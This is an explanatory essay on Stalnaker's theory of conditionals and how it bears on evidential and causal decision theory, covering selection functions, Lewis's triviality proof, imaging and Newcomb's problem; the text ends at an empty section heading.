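# Stalnaker's "A Theory of Conditionals" and its role in decision theory

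## What Stalnaker's 1968 paper says about "if"

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if A, then B", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes such sentences true. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Robert Stalnaker (1968) proposed that "if A, then B" is true when B is true in the possible world that makes A true and otherwise differs least from the actual one. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. He wrote the paper as a contribution to logic, but it matters to decision theory because a person making a choice has to ask what would happen if she took each option, and she will see the outcome of only the one she takes. Briggs's survey *Conditionals* also uses a conditional to describe the aim of choice, which is to pick an act such that, if one performs it, a good outcome is likely.

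Decision theorists formalize that advice by calculating the expected utility of each act, which is a weighted average. For each possible state of the world, they multiply the outcome's value to the agent (its utility) by a probability, then add up the products. The theories differ over which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state given the act, so the best act is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn she had done. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of what would happen if the agent did the act, holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out under that name in *Functional Decision Theory*, has the agent choose as if setting the output of her own decision function, wherever anyone computes or predicts it. All three can be stated as claims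 about conditionals, and in 1972 Stalnaker proposed using the probabilities of conditionals as the weights.

### From an opinion survey to a possible world

Stalnaker begins with the practical question of how people decide whether to believe a conditional. He imagines a true-or-false opinion survey during the Vietnam War, with one item stating that if the Chinese enter the conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons. He asks what a respondent should consider before answering.

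The simplest account treats "if" as the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its antecedent is false or its consequent is true. On that account, someone who firmly believes that the Chinese will stay out should mark the conditional "true" for that reason alone. Stalnaker calls this an obvious non sequitur, and he seems right, since disbelieving A is no reason to assert that if A, then B.

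The failure is worse for a person weighing her options, because every option she declines makes an antecedent false. If she stays off the roof, "if I jump, I will be hurt" and "if I jump, I will be unhurt" are both true as material conditionals, so she can't use either one to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, Quine made the general point in 1950 that all conditionals with false antecedents are true when read materially. The same article gives an older oddity from Hugh MacColl. On the material reading, either "if John is a physician, he is red-haired" or "if John is red-haired, he is a physician" must be true, whoever John is.

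Critics of the material conditional usually said that it leaves out the logical or causal connection that "if A, then B" asserts between A and B. Stalnaker's counterexample works however that connection is defined. Suppose a respondent thinks American use of nuclear weapons is inevitable for domestic reasons, such as a bellicose president and pressure from hawks in Congress, and that Chinese entry would make little difference either way. She believes the survey statement even though she thinks its two halves have nothing to do with each other. So a conditional can be true without a connection between its parts.

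Stalnaker's own answer starts from a remark by the Cambridge philosopher F. P. Ramsey about two people arguing over "if p, then q" while in doubt about p. Ramsey wrote that they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue on that basis about q. Philosophers now call this the Ramsey test. It explains why a connection between p and q seemed so important. If the respondent thinks Chinese entry would cause nuclear escalation, adding the belief that China will enter leads her to add the belief that escalation will follow. If she already expected escalation for other reasons, she keeps that belief. She accepts the conditional in both cases.

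Ramsey's remark covers people who have no opinion about the antecedent, A. Stalnaker extends it to people who think A is false. This case causes most of the difficulty, because they cannot add A to their beliefs without contradicting themselves. In his procedure, the believer adds A hypothetically, changes her other beliefs only as much as consistency requires while keeping A, and then checks whether the resulting beliefs include the consequent, B. She can usually make these changes in more than one way, an issue Stalnaker notes and defers until later in the paper.

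Besides a test for believing a conditional, Stalnaker needs a condition for its truth, which should not in general depend on what anyone believes. He therefore replaces the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, which he calls "the ontological analogue of a stock of hypothetical beliefs". A conditional is true if its consequent is true in the world where its antecedent is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual world. This minimal difference replaces the minimal adjustment of beliefs in the test.

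An example from Zucchi's *Minimal change conditionals* (2022) shows why Stalnaker's rule uses one world in which A is true rather than every such world. The sentence "If Kant had died in 1778, he would have left the *Critique of Pure Reason* incomplete" is plainly true, since he had not finished the book by then. Yet there are possible worlds in which Kant wrote faster and finished it before dying in 1778. If the sentence were a "strict" conditional, which requires the consequent to hold in every world where the antecedent is true, those worlds would make it false. Stalnaker's rule leaves them out because they differ from ours more than the supposition requires.

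### The selection function

Stalnaker makes the rule exact with a selection function f, which takes a proposition A and a world w and returns one world, f(A, w). The conditional, which he writes as A > B, is true in w if B is true in f(A, w), and false in w if B is false in f(A, w).

When an antecedent is impossible, f has no ordinary world to select. Stalnaker adds the absurd world, λ, only so that f has a world to return in these cases. Contradictions and all their consequences are true in λ. No other world is possible relative to λ, and λ is not possible relative to any other world.

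He then places four conditions on f:

1. A is true in f(A, w). Without this, a sentence like "if snow is white, then snow is white" could be false.
2. f(A, w) is λ only if no world possible relative to w makes A true. Everything is true in λ, so choosing it for a possible A would make "if A, then B and not-B" true, and a consistent assumption should not lead to a contradiction.
3. If A is already true in w, then f(A, w) is w itself. Whatever the standard of resemblance, no world resembles w more than w does. This is the rule now known as centering.
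4. If B is true in f(B′, w) and B′ is true in f(B, w), then f(B, w) and f(B′, w) are the same world.

The fourth condition prevents f from ranking the same two worlds in opposite orders. Suppose f selected world x for B and a different world y for B′, although B and B′ are both true in both worlds. Selecting x for B would rank x ahead of y, while selecting y for B′ would rank y ahead of x. Together with centering, the condition makes f behave as if all the worlds it can select were ranked in a single order by their resemblance to w, with w first.

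Centering makes A > B true whenever A and B are both true, a consequence that some philosophers dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example on each side. If someone flips a fair coin and it lands heads, it sounds odd at best to conclude that if someone had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads. But if a friend predicts "if you were to bet on heads, you would win", and you bet and win, the friend can fairly claim to have been right. Stalnaker and his main rival, David Lewis, both kept the principle and attributed the oddity to what speakers normally convey by using a conditional. For an agent, centering means that the conditional about the act she actually performs is true or false according to what actually happens, and f has to select a non-actual world only for the acts she does not perform.

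The logic that fits these conditions is a formal system Stalnaker calls C2, which he developed with Richmond Thomason. Its conditional is weaker than strict implication and stronger than the material conditional (written ⊃): if A ⊃ B is necessary then A > B is true, and if A > B is true then so is A ⊃ B. Its most disputed theorem is conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A > B or A > not-B is true. The proof takes a few lines. Axiom (a5) of C2 is

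(A > (B or C)) ⊃ ((A > B) or (A > C)).

When C is not-B, the left-hand side of axiom (a5) is A > (B or not-B). This is true because "B or not-B" is a tautology, so A ⊃ (B or not-B) is also a tautology and therefore necessary, and by axiom (a3) a necessary material conditional remains true when "⊃" is replaced with ">". The right-hand side of (a5), (A > B) or (A > not-B), is therefore true as well. If A is possible, the two cannot both be true, by axiom (a4), so exactly one is. If A is impossible, both are true, since B and not-B both hold in λ.

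Conditional excluded middle holds because, for a possible A, f returns one ordinary world, and B is either true or false there. Stalnaker thinks ordinary speech bears this out. People deny "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by saying that if Kennedy were alive, we would be in it, rather than by negating the whole sentence. The principle also matters for averages that use the probabilities of conditionals as weights, since weights must add up to one. It guarantees that they do, because for a possible act A and a set of rival states of which exactly one must obtain, exactly one of the conditionals "A > this state" is true.

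### Inferences that fail

Three patterns of inference that hold for both the material and the strict conditional fail for Stalnaker's conditional, ">". Stalnaker counts this in the theory's favor because these patterns seem to fail in English too.

Stalnaker's conditional is not transitive, so A > C does not follow from A > B and B > C. His example concerns J. Edgar Hoover, then director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a communist. If he were a communist, he would be a traitor. It does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would be a traitor. The inference fails because the premises concern different worlds. In the nearest world where Hoover is a communist, he is still an American official and betrays his country. The nearest world where he was born a Russian is further off, and there he is presumably a loyal Soviet citizen. Zucchi gives a counterexample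 with only two worlds. In the base world, p is false and q and r are true. In the other world, p and q are true and r is false. Supposing p selects the other world, where q is true, so p > q holds. Since q is already true in the base world, supposing q selects that world by centering, and r is true there, so q > r holds. But p > r fails, because r is false in the other world.

Strengthening the antecedent, the inference from A > B to (A and C) > B, fails. If I struck this match, it would light, but if I had soaked it in water overnight and then struck it, it would not. Transitivity fails too, because (A and C) > A is always true, so transitivity would let us infer (A and C) > B from A > B.

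Contraposition would take us from A > B to not-B > not-A. Here Stalnaker returns to the survey. Someone who thinks the North Vietnamese are holding out for a complete American withdrawal will accept that if the United States halts the bombing, North Vietnam will not agree to negotiate. She will reject the claim that if North Vietnam agrees to negotiate, the United States will not have halted the bombing. In the nearest world with negotiations, on her view, the Americans have stopped bombing and done much else besides. (Modus tollens survives: from A > B and the plain fact that not-B, one may still infer not-A.)

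Brogaard and Salerno, whose objection Briggs reports, dispute these examples. They hold that the context shifts between premises and conclusion, and that the inferences are valid within any fixed context. The order in which people say things offers some support. One can say that Sophie would have seen the baseball player Pedro Martínez if she had gone to the parade, and then add that she would not have seen him if she had gone and got stuck behind a tall person. In the reverse order, the claim that she would have seen him if she had gone sounds wrong. Sarah Moss explains this differently, saying that the claim may still be true but the speaker no longer knows it. The order effect is compatible with both accounts, so it does not refute Stalnaker. On either account, a verdict on an act described briefly may not hold when the same act is described more fully.

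### What context decides

Many functions satisfy all four conditions but select different worlds for the same antecedent. Stalnaker acknowledges this, and thinks that logic and all the non-conditional facts together may not settle whether a counterfactual is true (a counterfactual is a conditional about what would happen if something were so, whether or not it is). We must also say which differences between worlds count, and how much. He calls this the pragmatic problem of counterfactuals and does not claim to solve it.

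In Stalnaker's view, the word "if" has one meaning, and the context of use supplies the selection function, f. He compares it to words like "all". The truth of "All's well that ends well" depends on which things are under discussion, but the meaning of "all" stays the same when the domain changes. In the same way, the truth of "If wishes were horses, then beggars would ride" depends on the choice of f. He prefers this account for its simplicity and systematic coherence. Speakers can use "all" without naming a domain and "if" without naming a selection function, so further rules must guide them. Stalnaker offers only what he calls speculative remarks about those rules.

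Later work supplied one such rule. Most people accept "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have". Zucchi explains how Stalnaker handles both with a single connective. The first sentence is indicative, so f must select a world compatible with what the speakers already take for granted, including that somebody shot Kennedy. The second is subjunctive, so f may select a world outside that set, such as one in which Kennedy leaves Dallas alive. The antecedent and the logic are the same in both sentences, so the difference in verdict comes from the selection function.

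The 1968 paper contains one example that is close to a real decision. Stalnaker wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The world he imagines shares the actual world's history up to yesterday, including the boss and his dispositions and habits, and differs mainly in the request. Stalnaker uses the example to answer empiricists who doubt that anyone could have evidence about worlds nobody can visit. Because the selected world shares so much with the actual one, learning about the boss's mood from his secretary provides evidence about what would have happened. Stalnaker includes the shared history because it is natural to assume it when wondering about a raise, but none of the four conditions requires the past to stay the same. Someone who selected a world with a different past would break no law of C2.

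### Ties and limits

Lewis developed a rival version of the theory. In 1973 he rejected the assumption that there is always exactly one closest world, arguing that there are sometimes several and sometimes none.

His example of a tie, borrowed from Quine, supposes that the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. Would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? A world in which both are Italian and a world in which both are French seem equally close to ours, and neither answer sounds true, but conditional excluded middle requires one of them to be true. Lewis preferred to count A > B as true only when B holds in all the closest A-worlds, which makes both answers false and gives up the principle.

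The word "might" provides another argument against conditional excluded middle. It seems right that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian, and also that Verdi might have been French. On Lewis's account, "if A, might B" is the negation of "if A, would not-B". If conditional excluded middle also holds, "might" and "would" conditionals are equivalent whenever the antecedent is possible, but they clearly differ in meaning.

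According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker replied in 1980 that the Bizet case is one of vagueness. The ordinary notion of similarity does not settle which world is closer, and there are several equally good ways to make it precise. On some of them Bizet would have been Italian, and on others Verdi would have been French. Each conditional is true on some ways and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. But one or the other is true on every way, so their disjunction is true. Stalnaker takes "might" to express what is possible for all the speaker knows, and to apply to the whole conditional, as in "it might be that, if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian". On that reading, the "might" conditional is not equivalent to the "would" conditional.

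The reply preserves the logic, but context no longer determines a single selection function, only a range of acceptable ones, and some conditionals have no truth value.

Lewis argued that there need not be a closest world, using the example of a printed line one inch long. A world in which the line is an inch and a half long is less like ours than one in which it is an inch and a third, which is less like ours than one in which it is an inch and a quarter, and so on, so for any world in which the line is longer than an inch, another is closer to ours. Stalnaker answered that in most contexts such minute differences do not count toward similarity, and that where every difference in length does count, the bare supposition "if the line were more than an inch long" is inappropriate. John Pollock and Hans Herzberger found a stronger argument for his side. On Lewis's ordering, if the line were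 longer than an inch, it would be shorter than an inch and a half, and the same holds for an inch and a third and every other length greater than an inch. Together, these conditionals seem to imply that if the line were longer than an inch, it would be no longer than an inch. If Lewis is right about the ordering, he has to deny that the conditionals can be combined in this way, and many philosophers find that harder to accept than a closest world.

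The dispute over ties continues. In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz observe that conditional excluded middle has recently gained support from linguistic evidence, chiefly that denying "if A, would B" sounds the same as asserting "if A, would not-B". They question how much that evidence proves.

Another argument for conditional excluded middle bears more directly on decisions. Suppose nobody ever flips a certain fair coin. Most people would say there is a 50 percent chance that it would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and a 50 percent chance that it would have landed tails. The two conditionals exclude each other, so the probability that one or the other is true is 100 percent, as conditional excluded middle predicts. On Lewis's rule, if the closest worlds include some with heads and some with tails, both conditionals are false, and an expected-utility sum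 that used their probabilities as weights would give no weight to either outcome. Stalnaker's logic avoids that result. But on his reply about ties, "it would have landed heads" is neither true nor false, so it is not obvious what the 50 percent is a probability of.

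## The probability of a conditional and two kinds of expected utility

Using conditionals to calculate expected utility requires a probability for each of them, and Stalnaker's first account of that probability was very simple. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, proposed that the probability of "if A, then B" equals the probability of B given A:

P(A > B) = P(B | A).

According to what philosophers call Stalnaker's thesis, the probability of "if A then B" equals the probability of B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A), provided P(A) is above zero. In Stalnaker's example, the probability of "if Nixon is nominated then Johnson will win" should be the probability that Johnson will win given that Nixon is nominated.

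Ordinary judgments fit the thesis well. In *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, Bacon (2014) imagines a card drawn at random from a standard deck and lying face down. The obvious degree of confidence that it is a spade if it is black is one half, because half the black cards are spades. One half is also the probability of a spade given a black card. Stalnaker had a theoretical reason for the thesis too. He derived the axioms of C2 from it, so he could reach the same logic from degrees of belief as from possible worlds.

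### Lewis's triviality proof

Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proved that the thesis cannot hold in general. He assumed that it holds for every rational set of beliefs, and that a rational person revises her beliefs by conditioning, so that her new probability for any proposition is her old probability for it given what she has learned. His proof starts with any A and C for which "A and C" and "A and not-C" both have positive probability.

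1. Like any proposition, A > C has a probability that splits over C and not-C: P(A > C) = P(A > C | C) × P(C) + P(A > C | not-C) × P(not-C).
2. The thesis also holds for someone who has just learned C. So P(A > C | C) = P(C | A and C), which is 1.
3. It holds for someone who has just learned not-C. So P(A > C | not-C) = P(C | A and not-C), which is 0.
4. Putting these values into the first line gives P(A > C) = P(C).
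5. But the thesis, applied to the original beliefs, gives P(A > C) = P(C | A). So P(C | A) = P(C).

The last line would mean that A is never evidence for or against C. In Bacon's card example, the probability of a spade given a black card (one half) would have to equal the probability of a spade (one quarter).

Stalnaker could not easily reject the assumption about learning, because his 1970 definition already required the thesis to hold also for the beliefs a person would have after learning any further proposition. Others did reject it, and Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, answered two of their objections. The first was that not every proposition could be someone's total evidence, because if C is specific enough, not-C is too vague. Lewis reran the proof with only a finite set of rival evidence propositions and got the same result. The second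 objection was that nobody should become certain of her evidence, since she may have mistaken it. Lewis showed that the thesis still fails under Richard Jeffrey's rule, on which evidence raises a proposition's probability without raising it to one.

Lewis acknowledged that his proofs assume that a conditional means the same thing whoever's beliefs are in question, so the equation could still hold if the conditional's meaning varies with those beliefs. Bacon uses this possibility to defend the weaker thesis that the equation holds when the evidence that fixes the meaning of "if" in a context is the agent's total evidence. He proves that this thesis is consistent.

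The thesis matters for decision theory because, if it held for the conditional used in deliberation, two ways of calculating expected utility would always give the same result. EDT weights each state by P(S | A), and Stalnaker's later proposal weights it by P(A > S). The thesis would make these weights equal for every act and state. Lewis's proof shows that a conditional with a fixed meaning can't satisfy the thesis for every rational agent. The two theories can therefore give different results, but the proof gives no reason to prefer either one.

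Fusco (2024), in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, sets out a view on which the thesis applies to indicative conditionals ("if I do A, S will happen") and a different rule, due to Brian Skyrms, applies to subjunctive ones ("if I did A, S would happen"). On Skyrms's rule, the probability of the subjunctive is the agent's best estimate of the objective chance of S given A. Her example uses two coins, A and B, from the same factory. With equal probability, either both have a 90 percent chance of landing heads or both have a 10 percent chance. Heads on coin A is evidence that both coins favor heads, so the probability that coin B lands heads given that coin A does is (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.82. But how coin A lands has no influence on coin B, so the estimated chance of heads on coin B is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 either way. Someone who flips coin A and sees heads should raise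 her probability of heads on coin B to 0.82, while someone who places coin A heads up should leave it at 0.5.

### The letter of 1972

Stalnaker had argued for using conditionals in deliberation before Lewis published his proof. He did so in a letter dated 21 May 1972, which appeared in print as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He begins by noting that, for a fixed possible A, the numbers P(A > S) form a probability distribution of their own. He suggests that this distribution is good for deliberation, and defines expected utility as

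u(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × u(Sₙ),

where A is the proposition that the agent performs the act and S₁ to Sₙ are its possible outcomes, exactly one of which must occur.

Stalnaker uses P(A > S) because deliberation compares what will happen if one does something with what would happen if one did something else. The conditional probability P(S | A) instead measures how strongly the act is evidence for the outcome. An act can be good evidence for a desirable state without helping to bring it about. Stalnaker writes that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to perform the act, because the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that she was not changing the facts.

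An evidential and a causal connection can also occur together, and Stalnaker thinks his formula handles such mixtures. He imagines a man who is deciding whether to smoke and considers two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely. The first is that smoking causes cancer in some cases. The second is that people with a genetic disposition to cancer also tend to have a nervous temperament that inclines them to smoke. The man cannot independently find out whether he has that temperament, so his decision to smoke would be evidence about his genes. Stalnaker thinks the man should consider the probability of "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer", not the probability of cancer given that he smokes.

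Stalnaker gives no figures, but some invented ones show the difference. Suppose that on either explanation 20 percent of smokers and 5 percent of non-smokers get cancer, and that the man is as likely to smoke as not. Conditional probabilities put his risk at 20 percent if he smokes and 5 percent if he abstains, a gap of 15 points. The probabilities of the conditionals depend on which explanation is true. If smoking is the cause, his risk would be 20 percent if he smoked and 5 percent if he abstained. If genes are the cause, it is 12.5 percent either way. If he thinks the two explanations equally likely, averaging them gives 16.25 percent for smoking and 8.75 percent for abstaining. The gap is now 7.5 points, half the original, which seems right for someone who thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that smoking does any harm.

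### Imaging

Lewis's 1976 paper gives a procedure called imaging for computing P(A > S). For each possible world w, imaging moves all the probability the agent assigns to w to f(A, w), the A-world that Stalnaker's selection function picks for w. By centering, worlds where A is already true keep their probability. P(A > S) is the total probability, after these moves, of the worlds where S is true.

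The total is P(A > S), because A > S is true in w exactly when S is true in f(A, w). Conditioning also puts all the probability on A-worlds, but it does so by discarding the worlds where A is false and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, Lewis also proved a converse: any conditional whose probability always matches the result of some suitable method of revising beliefs must be a Stalnaker conditional for some way of selecting worlds.

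Imaging in this form needs a definite f(A, w) for every world, and some acts don't seem to have one. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Stalnaker's reply about ties allows that neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true in any world. Both would then have probability zero, so the bet's expected utility would be zero and the theory would permit taking it. Howard Sobel and James Joyce avoid the problem by letting imaging divide a world's probability among several A-worlds. Splitting it equally between heads and tails gives the bet its proper value of –$99.50. This departs from Stalnaker's formula, because the weights no longer have to be probabilities that some conditional is true.

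### Gibbard and Harper

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned Stalnaker's suggestion into a full theory. They defined two kinds of expected utility and argued that a rational agent maximizes the second:

V(A) = sum of P(S | A) × the value of A together with S

U(A) = sum of P(A > S) × the value of A together with S

V is the quantity that EDT maximizes. U is Stalnaker's formula, except that Stalnaker attached utility to the S's alone. As Gallow points out, this difference doesn't matter if each outcome is an act combined with a state, because "if A, then S" and "if A, then A and S" are the same proposition. Gibbard and Harper also kept Stalnaker's assumption of a single closest world, though Fusco notes in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that they had reservations about it.

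Their main addition was a definition of causal independence, which Dorst (2013) examines in detail in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. A state S is causally independent of the choice between acts A and B if A > S and B > S are both true or both false. When the states are independent in this sense, an agent may reason by dominance, that is, choose an act because it is better in every state. Each state then has the same weight for both acts, so the act that is better in every state must have the higher U. Fusco describes a student with a test tomorrow who would rather party than study, whether she is going to pass or fail. She can't use dominance to justify partying, because passing is not independent of her choice: "if I studied, I would pass" may be true while "if I partied, I would pass" is false.

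### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which U and V rank acts differently is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

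Suppose she currently thinks she is as likely to take one box as two. Four kinds of world are then possible. The second-to-last column gives each world's probability after she conditions on the act performed in that world, and the last column gives its probability after she images on that act.

| World | Payoff | Probability now | Conditioning on its act | Imaging on its act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
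| One-box, closed box full | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One-box, closed box empty | $0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-box, closed box full | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-box, closed box empty | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Conditioning on one-boxing discards the two-boxing worlds and doubles the probabilities of the one-boxing worlds. V is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends taking one box.

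The imaging column depends on which world f selects. Gibbard and Harper hold the contents of the closed box fixed, since her choice comes too late to affect them. Imaging on one-boxing then moves the 0.005 from "two-box, full" to "one-box, full" and the 0.495 from "two-box, empty" to "one-box, empty", so each one-box case has probability 0.5. U is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

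Both U figures depend on how likely she thinks she is to one-box. If she were 90 percent confident that she would, the closed box would be full with probability 0.892, and U would be $892,000 for one-boxing and $893,000 for two-boxing. The difference is always $1,000, because two-boxing adds the contents of the open box whatever is in the closed one. As *Two-boxing is irrational* points out, these results require a "non-backtracking" reading of the conditionals, on which the prediction stays the same when she supposes a different act.

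In his letter, Stalnaker endorses two-boxing. He had just come across Nozick's puzzle, and thought that the dominating act was the only rational choice, provided there is no backwards causation. He had believed this conflicted with maximizing expected utility, and was pleased that his version of the principle removed the conflict. He accepts that someone who has taken both boxes should bet that she will not get the million, and that if she had taken one box she should have bet the other way. But he writes that this gives her no reason to wish she had chosen differently, because she could have changed the fair betting odds but not the facts.

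### What happens when the agent updates on her act

The change in betting odds causes trouble for U, however. Gibbard and Harper proved in the same 1978 paper that the difference between U and V disappears if each conditional is assessed on the assumption that its antecedent is true. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(A > S | A) = P((A > S) and A) / P(A).

By centering, A > S is true in an A-world exactly when S is, so "(A > S) and A" is true in the same worlds as "S and A". Therefore P(A > S | A) equals P(S and A) / P(A), which is P(S | A). This equation differs from Stalnaker's thesis only in having P(A > S | A) in place of P(A > S), and because of that difference Lewis's proof does not apply to it.

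Fusco calls this result the collapse lemma, and uses it against an influential criticism of CDT. In 2007 Andy Egan argued that CDT goes wrong by having agents hold fixed their initial views about what causes what, even when performing the act would give them new evidence. In his example, Mary is considering whether to shoot Alfred, a dictator, and wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. Mary is fairly confident that her aim is good, and doesn't think she is likely to shoot. Her probability for "if I were to shoot, I would hit" is therefore high, and shooting has a higher U than not shooting. But shooting would be strong evidence that she has the lesion and will miss. Egan concludes that she should not shoot, and that the weight she should use is P(A > S | A), her probability for the conditional given that she performs the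 act.

By the collapse lemma, that weight is P(S | A), so Egan's proposal becomes EDT. This is awkward for him because he agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem, where EDT recommends one-boxing. Fusco says it is unclear how Egan could state a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and not shooting in Mary's case.

A defender of CDT might reply that using Egan's weights means evaluating each act from a different set of beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has updated on one-boxing assigns U values of $990,000 to one-boxing and $991,000 to two-boxing. If she has updated on two-boxing, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both cases, and one-boxing has the higher value only if she compares the $990,000 from the first case with the $11,000 from the second. This reply works less well for Mary, because neither act has the higher U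 after both updates. Once she has updated on shooting, she expects to miss, and U is higher for not shooting. Once she has updated on not shooting, she trusts her aim again, and U is higher for shooting.

Fusco thinks the lemma is just as inconvenient for CDT. Egan argues that, in general, agents who expect to learn something should treat their later beliefs as better informed than their present ones, and it is hard to see why their beliefs about what their acts would cause should be an exception. A causal decision theorist can answer that the lemma shows that Egan's argument is the same evidential reasoning that causal decision theorists already rejected in Newcomb's problem. Fusco finds it unsatisfying to rest the defense on centering, since the proof may show only that Gibbard and Harper chose the wrong formulation. It also doesn't help to drop conditional excluded middle and use conditionals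 about chances, such as "if I flipped this coin, the chance of heads would be one half", because Fusco proves that a similar collapse occurs there.

Fusco's preferred reply is that learning doesn't always work by conditioning. Someone who comes to accept that it might rain should give rain some probability, but if she had ruled rain out, conditioning could not raise its probability above zero. Conditionals about chances could be similar. An agent who is sure that an act would give S a certain chance should, once she has performed it, believe S to exactly that degree, even where conditioning would give a different number. This would stop the collapse, but such conditionals would no longer express ordinary propositions that are true in some worlds and false in others, as Stalnaker's did in 1968.

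## Which possible world a decision-maker should consider

Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends taking both boxes only because their selection function holds the contents of the closed box fixed. Stalnaker's four conditions do not require this. Another selection function also satisfies them, and with it the same formula recommends taking one box.

### A second selection function

Suppose instead that f holds fixed whether the predictor is right. If the predictor was right in the original world, f selects a world where the agent does the other act and the predictor is right about that. If it was wrong, f selects a world where the agent does the other act and it is wrong again. Imaging on one-boxing then moves the probability of 0.495 from "two-box, empty" to "one-box, full", and the 0.005 from "two-box, full" to "one-box, empty".

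| World | Payoff | Probability now | Imaging, contents fixed | Imaging, accuracy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, closed box full | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One-box, closed box empty | $0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Two-box, closed box full | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Two-box, closed box empty | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

With accuracy fixed, U is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

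This function meets the four conditions, as a ranking of the worlds from each starting point shows. The starting world comes first, then the world with the other act and the same accuracy, then the remaining two in any order. f(A, w) is the highest-ranked world from w where A is true. So A is true in the selected world, f returns λ only if A is true in none of the four worlds, and f selects w itself if A is already true there. Every selection from a given world uses the same ranking, so f never puts two worlds in opposite orders. A function that ranks worlds by contents meets the conditions for the same reasons. Both functions obey every law of C2, so the 1968 logic does not determine which one to use.

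The new U figures equal EDT's V figures only because the predictor is equally accurate about both acts. If it were right about 99 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers, and the agent thought herself equally likely to take one box or two, V for one-boxing would still be $990,000, while U with the predictor's accuracy held fixed would be $945,000. So Stalnaker's formula with this f differs from EDT, although both recommend one-boxing here.

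### Horgan's case for backtracking

Ordinary speakers use both kinds of selection. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, repeats an example from Frank Jackson in which Fred teeters on the edge of a tall building but does not jump. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another answers that Fred is not suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below, so he would have lived. Each remark sounds right in context. The second backtracks, because it changes the past to fit the jump. Lewis held in 1979 that speakers normally keep the past as it was but that some contexts call for backtracking. He did not think Newcomb's problem was one of those contexts.

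Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, argued that the agent in Newcomb's problem should consider worlds where the predictor is right about her choice. According to Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, the argument starts from the agent being virtually certain that the predictor has correctly predicted whatever she is about to do. Worlds where it errs are therefore irrelevant to her decision, and Stalnaker's selection function f should not select them. Horgan added that nothing comparable supports selecting those worlds. A two-boxer can only repeat that she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever is in the closed one, which already assumes that the contents would stay the same.

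The argument seems to prove too much. An agent who is 99 percent sure that she will take both boxes is also about 98 percent sure that the closed box is empty. By the same reasoning, she could dismiss worlds where it is full and conclude that if she took one box, she would get nothing. Horgan's later work suggests an answer. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) reports that he came to rely on "act-independent knowledge", which does not depend on any evidence about which act the agent will choose. Her confidence in the predictor qualifies because it comes from the predictor's record, but her belief that the box is empty does not, because it comes from expecting to take both boxes.

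thiagovscoelho objects that nobody can know that an act will match a prediction without knowing what both are, or knowing of some mechanism that links them and that leaves no room for deliberation. This seems too strict, since a long record of success is evidence that the next prediction will be right, even for someone who doesn't know what it is. But Horgan himself no longer thinks his argument settles the question. In his later essays he holds that an agent may disregard the worlds where the predictor errs, but cannot show that she must. He concludes that Newcomb's problem brings two real principles of practical reason, expected utility and dominance, into conflict.

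### Reasons for holding the past fixed

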